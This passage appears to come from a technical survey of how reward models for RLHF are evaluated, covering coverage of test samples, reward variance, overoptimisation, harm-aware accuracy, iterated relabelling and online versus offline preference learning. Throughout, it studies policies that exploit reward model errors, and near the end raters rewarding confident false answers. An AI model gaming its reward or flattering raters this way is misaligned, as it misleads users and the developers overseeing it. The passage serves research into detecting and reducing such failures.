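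The benchmark's validation used six reward models and a policy with only half a billion parameters. The Spearman correlation between benchmark accuracy and the policy's results was 0.257 for best-of-16 and 0.371 for PPO. Coverage may partly explain these low correlations. The benchmark tests a fine distinction between two polished responses, whereas responses from such a small policy probably differ mainly in basic quality.

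Ma and colleagues call accuracy on their benchmark a faithful predictor, and two older personalised benchmarks did worse. But a random ordering of six reward models would reach a correlation of 0.371 or more about one time in four. The narrow confidence intervals they report show that they measured each reward model's accuracy precisely, but the sample is still only six reward models. The least accurate one, at 54%, produced the second-best results under both methods. Without that model, the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9.

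The raw results are more informative than the correlations. Best-of-16 improved on the starting policy with all six reward models. PPO, which the team ran without a KL penalty, made the policy worse with two of them. With the largest reward model, the average score fell from 0.136 to 0.077, and almost to zero in two of the three subject areas. That reward model was the most accurate of the six by over 11 percentage points.

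### Accurate reward models that train slowly

Training can also give disappointing results even when the reward model makes no ranking errors. Razin and colleagues studied the effect of low reward variance, where a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to produce.

Policy gradient training raises a response's probability in proportion to how far its score is above the average. Suppose a policy has three equally likely answers and a reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, in the right order. The reward model's accuracy is 100%, but the best answer is only 0.01 above the average. If the scores were 0, 0.5 and 1, the push towards the best answer would be 50 times as strong. Small gaps between scores also limit how far the policy moves under a KL penalty. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy under the first set of scores makes the best answer only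 about 1.5 times as likely as the worst.

Developers commonly rescale rewards, which would fix this example. Rescaling helps less if most of the reward model's range covers responses that the policy never gives, such as gibberish scored at −10.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount, whether proxy or true, is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

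In the example, the variance is 2,500 times smaller under the first set of scores, so this minimum time is about 14 times as long. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, the paper also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if it gives a single good response a far higher score than everything else.

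They tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using a strong reward model as the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing data set. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true rewards but keeping their order, which gave it perfect accuracy and low variance. After one pass through the training prompts, they measured how much the true reward had risen.

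| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the rise in true reward |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on responses from the data set | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and overall accuracy | 0.94 |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones did. In the first few passes, training on some proxies worked better than training on the true reward.

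These correlations also come from only six reward models, and Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the negative signs depend on including the artificial one. Accuracy still matters when variance is high. With longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. Language models trained with accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward with less KL divergence.

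Coverage and variance are hard to separate among the other five. As the share of training pairs from the policy's own responses fell from 100% to 0%, accuracy rose from 63% to 76% on the data set's responses but fell from 66% to 59% on the policy's own, and the variance halved. A benchmark made from the data set would therefore have favoured the reward model with the least variance and the worst coverage of the policy. Experiments that vary only the test responses can isolate the effect of coverage. Accuracy also treats every disagreement with the true reward as harmful, an assumption that *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) rejects.

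The proxy reward during training helps distinguish the two causes. If the variance is too low, the proxy reward hardly rises, whereas in overoptimisation it keeps rising. The reward from RRM-32B rose steadily as the policy got worse, so low variance cannot explain that collapse. The cause is less clear for the Llama-based reward models in Malik and colleagues' study, because a best checkpoint score of 54.5 could mean that the policy never improved much or that it soon began to deteriorate.

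Reward variance depends on the policy, so a benchmark can't list it as a fixed property of a reward model. Razin and colleagues trained several language models on four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, and the best choice differed from one language model to another. The reward model with the lowest score had the highest variance for every policy. Training on it raised its own reward the most, but it was too inaccurate for this to bring a higher true reward. Developers can measure the variance for their own policy before training, without human labels, by sampling several responses to each prompt and scoring them with the reward model.

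## Which test prompts and responses predict training results best?

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues) isolated the effect of coverage by keeping the reward models and the training fixed and changing only the test sample. The experiment treated each reward model in turn as the true reward.

### Ninety pairs of true and proxy reward

The team took about 105,000 preference comparisons and made ten versions of the data, each with a different share of its labels reversed. They trained one reward model on each version. Any of the ten models could then serve as the true reward, with each of the other nine as a proxy, which gave 90 pairs.

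The policy was Llama 3 8B Instruct. The team optimised it on 2,733 RewardBench prompts with best-of-1,280 (about 6.2 nats) and with PPO. They ran PPO without a KL penalty. For each pair, they calculated

gain in true reward from optimising the proxy / gain in true reward from optimising the true reward

A value of 1 means the proxy worked as well as the true reward, and a negative value means the policy ended up worse than it started.

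The Spearman correlation between this ratio and ranking accuracy on RewardBench's response pairs was 0.753 for best-of-n and 0.610 for PPO. Picking the most accurate proxy beat picking at random but often missed the best one. The resulting policy's mean reciprocal rank among the nine (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on) was 0.633 for best-of-n and 0.517 for PPO, against 0.31 for a random pick.

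These figures probably overstate how well accuracy predicts results in practice, because reversing labels produces reward models that range neatly from clean to noisy. How well accuracy predicts also depends on how the reward models differ. In further best-of-n experiments, it predicted results markedly less well when the models were trained on growing portions of the data than when they differed in size but used the same data. The PPO figure is also unstable. A separate comparison, also using the same reward models and no KL penalty, gave a correlation of 0.484, compared with 0.669 at a penalty of 0.05 and 0.627 at 0.10. Wen and colleagues think a moderate penalty makes training more local and therefore more predictable.

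### Equal accuracy, different outcomes

If a proxy's only fault were independent, normally distributed noise, accuracy would determine how much of the proxy reward is real. Wen and colleagues solved their equations for this numerically, but the relation has a simple form:

share of proxy reward that is real = sin²(180° × (accuracy − ½))

At 75% accuracy, half of the proxy reward is real. At 90% accuracy, about 90% is.

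Some best-of-n results were far from this curve. More optimisation hardly ever lowered the true reward when the reward model trained on unaltered labels supplied it, but when the model trained with 15% of its labels reversed did so, the true reward eventually fell for nearly every proxy. Proxies of similar accuracy behaved quite differently, so some other kind of error must have been involved.

### Responses from the policy, and responses of the right quality

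The coverage argument is a reason to test a reward model on responses from the model that developers will optimise. Wen and colleagues built test sets, each from a single language model's responses, and correlated reward models' accuracy on each set with the same training results.

| Source of test responses | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (the policy) | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
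| Qwen2 7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |
| RewardBench's original mixture | 0.753 | 0.610 |

The policy's own responses gave the best predictions for PPO and the worst for best-of-n. For PPO, their correlation was only 0.04 higher than the original mixture's, about as much as the correlation varied between resampled test sets, so sampling from the policy brought no consistent gain. However, these responses came from the policy before training, and PPO may have moved it far from them. For best-of-n, the candidates come from the untrained model, but a few random responses per prompt rarely include anything like the highest-scoring response of 1,280.

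The quality of the responses mattered more than their source. The team ranked many responses to each prompt by true reward, divided them into bins, and built each test pair by drawing the better and worse response from chosen bins. Pairs of a high-ranked and a middling response best predicted PPO results, while pairs of a middling and a low-ranked response best predicted best-of-n results.

Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimises harder than best-of-n and so reaches responses of higher true quality, where agreement between the proxy and the true reward matters most. This is plausible, although best-of-1,280 is also fairly strong selection. Another possible reason is that an inaccurate proxy often gives its top score to a response of middling true quality, so best-of-n returns many such responses.

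*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) makes the related argument that average rewards on held-out prompts can hide disagreements about high-reward responses, which affect optimisation more. It proposes comparing the full distributions of proxy and true reward scores at intervals during training. Two reward models can have the same distribution of scores and still give high scores to different responses, so comparing distributions can't replace a ranking test.

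### Changed prompts and extra responses

For best-of-n, accuracy on one kind of prompt predicted results on the same kind fairly well. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.610 with best-of-n results in mathematics, while accuracy on the four other categories reached at most 0.343. This pattern did not hold for PPO, where accuracy on mathematics prompts was the worst predictor of results in mathematics, at 0.145, and accuracy on safety prompts was the best, at 0.313. Wen and colleagues think that the different kinds of prompts influence one another during PPO because every update changes the same model.

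They also had GPT-4o rewrite a growing share of the test prompts while the training prompts stayed the same. The rewriting made little difference to how well best-of-n results could be predicted, but for PPO the correlation fell steadily as the share of rewritten prompts grew.

Using more responses per prompt improved prediction slightly. With five responses instead of two, the correlation rose from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. For a fixed total number of responses, adding responses to each prompt generally improved prediction more than adding prompts, though the advantage was smaller in large samples. But five responses form ten pairs, so comparing them all takes more labelling than comparing two. When the team fixed the number of comparisons and simulated labelling mistakes, extra responses still helped somewhat for best-of-n but did not significantly help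 for PPO.

### Sixteen tests for mathematics reward models

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, varied the test sample for 14 publicly available reward models. They chose mathematics because the true reward there is simply whether the answer is correct. They let each reward model choose among up to 1,024 solutions per problem and summarised the outcome as a "degree of overoptimisation":

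γ = ∫|f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫f(x) dx

Here x is the square root of the KL divergence, f is the true reward from selecting with the true reward, and g is the true reward from selecting with the proxy. Both integrals run from no optimisation to the strongest tested. A perfect proxy has γ = 0, and one no better than random selection has γ near 1, even if the true reward never falls. So γ measures regret averaged over strengths of optimisation more than overoptimisation in the usual sense.

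Measuring γ takes over 500,000 model runs per reward model, so the team compared 16 designs for a small test that would predict γ. The table gives r², the squared correlation between test score and γ, for seven of these designs, with a policy specialised in mathematics.

| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Correct against incorrect | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | GPT-4 before preference training | 1 against 1 | 0.03 |
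| Human-written | Randomly chosen model | 1 against 1 | 0.25 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | GPT-4 before preference training | 1 against 1 | 0.18 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Randomly chosen model | 1 against 1 | 0.82 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o solution in three styles | 1 against 3 | 0.21 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three random models | 1 against 3 | 0.92 |
| Three random models | Three random models | 3 against 3 | 0.94 |

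The top row shows the design of RewardBench's mathematics section. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens because they omitted steps, while GPT-4o's rewritten versions averaged 407. A reward model can score well on such pairs by recognising length or style without checking the mathematics. ArmoRM, a general-purpose reward model, scored 98.7% on this design, while the specialised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 66.4%. In best-of-64, however, the specialised model's choices were correct 52.8% of the time and ArmoRM's 37.8%.

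From these results, Kim and colleagues recommend building tests from correct and incorrect responses that differ in little except correctness, with several of each for every prompt, drawn from a wide range of models. In code and safety, a test built this way tracked best-of-16 results better than RewardBench did, although the safety results were noisy. None of the 16 designs used the policy's own solutions, so the results don't establish whether a mixture of responses from other models works better than the policy's own.

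### A trade-off that rests on ten training runs

Kim and colleagues also report that the designs most closely correlated with γ were not the best predictors of PPO results. One design had an r² of 0.83 with those results, while another that tracked γ more closely had 0.74. They connect this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and advise benchmark designers to monitor γ without trying to maximise agreement with it.

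Recalculating from the published scores shows that the two designs use the same six solutions per problem and differ only in scoring. The design at 0.74 counts a problem as passed only if all three correct solutions outscore all three incorrect ones. The design at 0.83 averages over the nine correct-incorrect pairs. The strict score suits best-of-n, where one overrated wrong solution is enough to make the selection wrong. γ also comes from best-of-n. PPO learns from many sampled responses at once, so an average over pairs may describe its training signal better.

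The difference is too small to establish a general rule. It comes from ten reward models whose PPO policies all solved between 26.0% and 30.2% of 500 problems, a range of 21 problems. Leaving out one reward model, Skywork's PRM, narrows the gap to 0.83 against 0.79. With the team's other policy, the figures are 0.82 and 0.78. Kim and colleagues' practical advice still makes sense, because γ describes one optimisation method and a developer may use another.

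### Errors that do no harm

Ranking accuracy counts every misranking equally, even on an ideal sample. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues worked out which reward errors matter for policy gradient training. In their simplest model, the update for each response equals its current probability times the gap between its score and the policy's average score.

In one of the paper's examples, the best response has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%. A mediocre response has a true reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and three bad responses, each with a reward of −1, share the remaining 45%. The average reward is 0, so training on the true reward pushes the mediocre response up by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the best one by only 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The policy concentrates on the mediocre response and stays there for a long time. If a proxy wrongly scores the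 mediocre response −1, the average drops to −0.9. The best response then gets a push of 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 and every other response gets a negative one, so training moves directly towards the best response.

| Reward error | Effect on policy gradient training |
|---|---|
| A high score for a bad response | Harmful, because the policy can move to it |
| A middling score for a common bad response | Harmful, because the policy can stall there |
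| A wrong score below the policy's average | Usually benign, unless the response is the best one |
| A wrong score for a very improbable response | Benign for a limited time |
| A low score for a common mediocre response | Can be beneficial |

Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre response can cause an arbitrarily long delay if the best response is rare enough. But making the best response 1,000 times rarer raises the proven ratio between the two training times by a factor of only 1.7.

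### How long improbable errors stay harmless

The claim about improbable responses seems to conflict with the case of the flawed answer that appears once in 10,000 times and eventually takes over. The conflict disappears once training time enters the calculation. Suppose that the proxy and the true reward differ only on a set of responses Z. By the paper's Proposition 2, the policies trained on the two rewards differ by at most ε up to time T if

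starting probability of Z ≤ 2ε / (Δ × exp(10B²T))

- ε is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses.
- Δ is the largest reward error in Z.
- B is the length of the longest feature vector that the policy uses to represent a response.
- T is training time, roughly the number of steps times the step size.

With ε = 0.01 and Δ = B = 1, the tolerated probability shrinks very quickly.

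| Training time T | Largest tolerated probability of Z |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 50 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 7,400 |
| 1 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 24 billion |
| 5 | 1 in 260,000 billion billion |

For the one-in-10,000 flaw, the guarantee holds only up to T ≈ 0.53. If two equally likely responses had scores of 1 and −1, training for that long would raise the better one's probability from 50% to only about 63%.

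The bound is very conservative in this case. If the acceptable answer is always the same one and shares no features with the flawed answer, the simple model's equations can be solved exactly. The flawed answer's probability stays below 1% until T ≈ 9,900 and passes 50% at T ≈ 10,000. A check at any time in the first 98% of that run would have found almost nothing wrong. Real language models represent many responses with shared features, so rewarding common answers can also make a rare flawed one more likely, and it could pass 50% much sooner.

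Proposition 2 therefore justifies leaving improbable responses out of the test sample only when training is short and uses policy gradients. It doesn't cover best-of-10,000 sampling, which usually returns the flawed answer without any training.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues turned the point about below-average scores into a measure. Each test item has a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and one or more worse responses y⁻. Let r be the reward model's score and V̄(x) its average score on the starting policy's own responses to x, which they estimated from ten samples. Then

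harm-aware accuracy = share of items where max r(x, y⁻) < max{r(x, y⁺), V̄(x)}

Ordinary accuracy compares the worse response's score only with r(x, y⁺), the preferred response's score. Suppose the reward model scores the preferred response 0.2 and the worse one 0.4. This is an error under ordinary accuracy. If the policy's average score is 0.5, it is not an error under harm-aware accuracy, because training would push the policy away from both responses. If the average is 0.3, it is an error under both measures.

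Harm-aware accuracy has a weakness when the test responses come from other models. If a reward model overrates everything the policy writes, V̄(x) is high, so most of the test responses fall below it and the accuracy approaches 100%.

The team tested the measure on four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained each one on 13 reward models, with three runs per combination, a light KL penalty of 0.01 and two passes over about 9,800 prompts. Another reward model served as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated with the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by it usually lost less true reward. However, every correlation was below 0.4 and some were negative.

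In a further variant, they gave more weight to test items whose responses were likely under the policy. This did not reliably help, but the weights were very mild, so the result is only weak evidence against matching the test sample to the policy. To avoid penalising long responses, the team used the average probability per token instead of the probability of the whole response. If one 500-token response averages 0.50 per token and another 0.45, their weights differ by a factor of 1.1, but their actual probabilities differ by a factor of about 10²³. Weights based on actual probabilities would have concentrated nearly all the weight on a handful of items, so reweighting a fixed sample was unlikely to reproduce the policy's distribution with either kind of weight.

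The main tests measured accuracy on prompts from the policy's training data. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted training results markedly worse, with negative correlations. The team had relabelled RewardBench 2 with the same true reward, so a different standard of quality can't explain the drop. They attribute it to the different prompts, but the responses also changed, and the experiment does not separate the two.

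### Testing the candidates that the reward model selects

An evaluator can also test a reward model on the responses it would select. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for robots in *Trusting Imagined Futures*. They wanted better training examples for a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. For each starting position, they had an existing sequence of movements and four alternatives. A video model predicted what each sequence would look like, and a reward model scored the predicted videos. The team had also run every sequence in a simulator, so they knew how good each one was.

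In 310 of 384 test positions, the reward model scored an alternative highest. In 219 of those 310 (71%), the alternative was worse than the existing sequence. Average quality still rose slightly, from 0.444 to 0.460 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the improvements must have been larger than the losses. Training on randomly chosen candidates gave worse results than training on the existing sequences, which suggests that most alternatives were worse to begin with and that the 71% is not purely an effect of selecting candidates the reward model overestimates.

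Kong and colleagues then trained a second model, the auditor, to detect serious overestimates from the pattern of the reward model's predictions. Of the 310 selected alternatives, 23 were serious overestimates. Given one of these and one of the other alternatives, the auditor assigned the higher risk to the overestimate 77% of the time. They accepted an alternative only if its predicted advantage was large enough and the auditor rated its risk low. This left 111 replacements, of which 53% were worse than the existing sequence. Average quality was no higher than without the audit. But the robot policy trained on the selected examples succeeded in 76.3% of simulated trials, compared with 74.2% for selection by reward alone and 73.3% for the existing sequences.

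These gains are modest and come from selecting among only five candidates, and the auditor needed thousands of executed sequences to learn from. The same idea could save far more labelling when selection is strong. To have a 95% chance of catching the one-in-10,000 flaw in a random sample, someone has to judge about 30,000 answers. If the evaluator instead splits those answers into three groups of 10,000 and has someone judge only the top scorer in each, the chance is still 95% with only three human judgements. The computer still has to generate and score all 30,000 answers.

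Such a test finds only overestimates, so the evaluator also needs some responses that the reward model ranks low. The selected responses differ from one reward model to the next, which makes scores harder to compare than on a fixed benchmark. An evaluator choosing between several reward models can reduce this problem by pooling the responses that each model ranks highest and labelling the pool once.

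### Matching the sample to the policy and the optimiser

As selection gets stronger, the selected answers come mostly from a very small part of the starting model's output. Half of the answers returned by best-of-16 are in the top 4.2% of that output by proxy score, and half of those returned by best-of-1,280 are in the top 0.054%. A random sample of 1,000 responses contains about 42 from the top 4.2%, but it has a 58% chance of containing none from the top 0.054%. A sample that predicts best-of-16 results well can therefore be nearly useless for predicting best-of-1,280 results, even with the same policy, prompts and reward model.

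The importance of a ranking error also depends on the policy. Misranking responses that all score below the policy's average usually does no harm, so the same error can be a useful warning for a weak policy, whose average is low, but almost irrelevant for a stronger one.

A good test sample for a planned training run therefore has prompts like those in the run, several responses to each at about the quality the policy will reach, and the responses that the reward model scores highest. Before training, the evaluator can get these responses only from the starting model or from other models. The starting model is enough for best-of-n, because it generates every candidate. But PPO can make a response thousands of times more likely through many small updates, so the responses that matter late in the run may be ones the starting model would almost never produce.

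## Does labelling the current policy's outputs close the gap?

The ideal coverage distribution for testing a reward model is the distribution of responses from the policy optimised for it, but that policy does not exist until someone has run the optimisation. If its responses reveal an error and the developer corrects the reward model, optimising for the corrected model produces a different policy, and the test has to be repeated on the new policy's responses.

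Developers usually try to close the gap by training a policy on the current reward model, labelling a sample of the policy's responses, refitting the reward model and repeating the process. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* traces this practice to a 2022 Anthropic paper, whose reward model was unreliable on high-scoring responses because its training data contained few of them. The Atari agents described earlier also learned this way until the researchers froze the reward model.

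### What one round of labels certifies

Suppose the acceptable answers to a prompt are worth 0.5 and the reward model scores them correctly. Two flawed answers, A and B, are worth 0, and the starting model gives each with probability 1 in 10,000. The reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0.9. At β = 0.025, the optimal policy gives A 98.2% of the time and B 1.8%. Twenty labelled answers from this policy are enough to reveal the error on A, but there is a 70% chance that none of them is B. If refitting the reward model corrects only A's score, the next policy gives B 99.9% of the time.

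Each round of labels therefore tests the reward model on the previous policy's responses, and refitting the reward model changes the next policy. The loop ends sooner if the reward model generalises from A to B, for instance because both have the same misleading style. If it treats every flaw separately, the loop may need a round for each flaw.

Labelling the policy's own responses rarely uncovers answers that the reward model underestimates, such as the excellent answer scored 0 in the earlier example. Training makes such answers even rarer in later samples.

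The iterated RLHF paper connects the loop to performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they later face. A reward model is performatively stable if refitting it on responses from the policy optimised against it leaves it unchanged. Such a model can still underrate the excellent answer. The loop is also not guaranteed to reach a stable model, because the convergence theorem requires small changes in the reward model to cause only small changes in the policy's output, and they can cause large ones. In the earlier example with a single flawed answer, the optimal policy at β = 0.05 gives that answer 69% of the time. Lowering the answer's score by 0.1 reduces this to 23%, and raising it by 0.1 increases it to 94%.

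### Four rounds of relabelling

In the same paper, researchers ran the loop for four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the large reward model labelled them. The researchers then fitted a 70-million-parameter proxy and trained a policy on it using PPO with a very light KL penalty.

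In the first round, the true reward collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the starting model, and ended up negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at that distance. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained under every variant of the loop. In each round, the distributions of proxy and true scores were most alike when the policy's responses resembled the latest training data, and became less alike as the policy moved further.

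Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. However, the pool had grown to four times its original size by the last round, and more data reduces overoptimisation even without better coverage. A variant that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons, no more than in the first round, also avoided the collapse. This is good evidence that the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number, although this variant had four runs and the others had eight.

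In these variants, every round restarted from the original model. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy did much worse. They overoptimised in the second round, and their average true reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. By then their outputs varied too little for further training to have much effect, even with a better reward model.

### Reweighting the old labels

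*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes refitting the reward model for each new policy without collecting new labels.

Its argument concerns reward models too simple to match human preferences exactly. Suppose the true reward for an answer of x hundred words is 10x − x², which rises up to 500 words and then falls, but the reward model can only fit a straight line. The best line rises by 6 points per 100 words for answers of 100 to 300 words, and falls by 6 points per 100 words for answers of 700 to 900 words. If the starting model writes short answers, even unlimited labels on them produce the rising line, and a policy trained on it writes longer and longer answers. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent, because more data does not bring it to the best fit for the later policy. A reward model flexible enough to fit the whole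 curve would avoid this problem, given enough data at every length.

The remedy is importance weighting, which gives each old comparison a weight:

weight = density ratio of the preferred response × density ratio of the rejected response

Here the density ratio is the probability the current policy assigns to a response divided by the probability the starting model assigns to it. Both models can compute this probability for any response, so the ratio is easy to calculate. With unlimited data, weighting the fit by this ratio gives the same result as fitting to newly labelled responses from the current policy.

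With limited data, a few comparisons can receive most of the weight. In the earlier example of three answers, training raised the false answer's share from 1% to 90%. Among 1,000 random comparisons from the starting model, about 20 pair the false answer with a different one. Those 20 would receive 97% of the weight given to all comparisons of different answers. The paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. If each density ratio can reach 10, the largest weight is 100, and keeping the bound the same takes 10,000 times as many comparisons.

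Weighting also requires that the starting model can produce every response the later policy produces. Language models satisfy this in principle, but a finite sample still leaves out most responses. With the one-in-10,000 flaw, 1,000 comparisons have an 82% chance of containing no flawed answer to reweight.

The paper demonstrates the principle on a task where each action is a point in a square and the true reward is a bumpy surface. The reward model was a network with only four hidden units, too small to fit the whole surface. It was accurate near the starting policy, but ordinary training soon moved the policy out of that region, and the true reward rose and then fell. Refitting with full importance weights after every 200,000 samples made the reward model accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds. The conditions were favourable because the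 starting policy's samples covered the whole square.

The language experiments used a public reward model with 8 billion parameters as the true reward. The table gives the share of prompts on which this model scored the policy's response above a reference response.

| Task | Policy | Standard training | Reweighted, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summarisation | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
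| Summarisation | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summarisation | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row of the table averages several runs. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, provided both the labels and the final evaluations of summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

The weights may account for little of this improvement. To keep the fit stable, the researchers raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. The method also changes the KL penalty to hold the policy near the previous round's policy instead of the starting model. In one set of single runs, standard training reached 59.6%, changing the penalty alone reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The change in the penalty therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the gain.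 Refitting alone may explain some of the rest, since a new reward model has different random errors for the policy to exploit. A run with exactly equal weights would show how much the weights contribute.

Another way to avoid new labels is to update the reward model on comparisons derived from its own scores. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this at every training step, after feeding the policy's internal activations into the reward model. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, rose by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. However, if the reward model gives a bad response the top score, the new comparison marks that response as preferred, so these labels can't correct that mistake.

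### How coverage can improve from round to round

With new labels in every round, theory predicts that each batch can be more informative than the last. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO) on a new batch of n comparisons from the current policy each round. Let r be the distance between the current policy's parameters and those of the ideal policy. Let C(r) measure how badly a policy at that distance can cover the ideal policy's responses, with 1 meaning full coverage. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their bound for one round is

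(next distance)² ≤ C(r) / n

As the policy gets closer to the ideal, C falls, and the same number of labels brings the policy closer still. C is at most e^(2r), and the table uses this worst case, with a starting distance of 3 and batches of 100.

| Round | Distance before | C | Bound on distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 403 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 56 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4.4 | 0.21 |
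| 4 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 1.3 | 0.11 |

If all 500 comparisons came from the starting policy, the bound would be 0.90. With batches of 40, the bound after the first round would be 3.2, which is no improvement, so the first batch still has to be large enough to overcome the starting policy's poor coverage. Reducing the distance from R to ε can take about C(R)/ε² comparisons with offline learning, whereas learning in rounds takes about C(R) × ln(R/ε) or R²/ε², whichever is larger.

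The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula for the true reward, and that known features can express the ideal policy exactly. The argument for reweighting assumes the opposite, that the reward model cannot express the true reward. Kim and colleagues also design a sampler that needs no trained policy. If half of each batch comes from a fixed distribution spread across all feature directions, two rounds are enough, and the number of labels no longer depends on C. This would be close to an ideal offline sample, but it requires known features and a separate calculation for every prompt.

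In their summarisation experiment, five rounds of on-policy training kept improving the policy, while offline training peaked early. But the offline run reused its first batch five times, while the on-policy run received five new batches, so the difference could be due to better coverage, extra labels, or both.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* that, under a KL penalty with weight β, a policy whose penalised reward is close to the best achievable also covers the best policy's responses. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β = 1, a policy that falls short by 0.1 covers them with an average density ratio, best policy to this one, of at most about 1.9. At β = 0.1, the bound for the same shortfall is about 485 million. The guarantee fails without a penalty, because two policies can be almost equally good and have no responses in common.

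### Fresh samples without fresh labels

Online training often samples from the current policy without collecting new labels for those samples. Standard RLHF, for example, scores them with a reward model that was fitted once. DPO in its original, offline form draws no new samples.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that offline methods such as DPO need broader coverage. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The starting model gives each of the first two half the time and never gives the third. The first two are equally good, so the ideal policy leaves them at 50% each. DPO's implied reward is β times the logarithm of the density ratio. If β = 0.05 and the implied reward of both answers is just 0.01 too low, their probabilities drop to 41% each. The remaining 18% goes to the third answer, about which the data contain no information.

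RLHF measures its KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so it would penalise the third answer. If the reward model's scores all lie between −R and R, the trained policy stays within 2R/β nats of the starting model, and the data need to cover only policies within that distance. That can still include very different policies. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is 40 nats, so a policy within it could always give a response that the starting model gives about once in 200 million billion samples.

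The reward model stays fixed throughout this proof, so the fresh samples constrain the policy but don't correct any scores. Song and colleagues tested that effect by adding a KL penalty, computed on fresh, unlabelled samples, to DPO. For a 2.8-billion-parameter summarisation model, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49 nats. Full online RLHF still performed better, which they think suggests that coverage may not explain all of its advantage.

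Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the coverage explanation in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained policies online and offline with the same loss function on four preference data sets, and online training generally gave better policies at the same KL divergence. They then shuffled all the comparisons from the online runs and trained new policies offline on them. The shuffled data had exactly the same coverage as the online data, but in most cases the new policies did little better than those from ordinary offline training. Replaying the comparisons in their original order reproduced the online result, and light shuffling did no harm. The policy apparently learns most from responses close to those it currently gives.

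However, shuffled data nearly matched online training on the Chatbot Arena data set, and also did so when the policy learned only to imitate the better response in each pair. With policies up to 16 times larger, the gap between shuffled and online training narrowed on two of three data sets, so coverage may explain more of the difference in larger models. In the setting that Kim and colleagues analyse, the loss has a single minimum, which the order of the data would not change. Order evidently does matter for real networks trained for a limited number of steps.

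This experiment is evidence about how policies learn, and coverage may still matter for judging a reward. Tang and colleagues labelled the online samples with a fixed preference model, and the model's accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the original data. They also used each policy's own probabilities to predict preferences. The offline policies ranked the original comparisons more accurately than the online ones but wrote worse responses.

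### Costs, mistaken labels and late answers

Refitting the reward model once per round is practical. In the summarisation experiments with reweighting, each refit took 52 minutes and each round of policy training took 169 minutes. New human labels are the larger expense, and training has to wait for them in every round.

Those labels may also become less reliable as the policy gets better at pleasing raters. Suppose raters prefer a confident false answer to a correct one 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the false answer a score 0.41 higher, and at β = 0.05 optimisation multiplies the odds of the policy giving the false answer rather than the correct one by about 3,300. As with sycophancy, more labels of the same kind would not remove the bias. This problem could not appear in the relabelling experiments above, because their labels came from reward models, not people.

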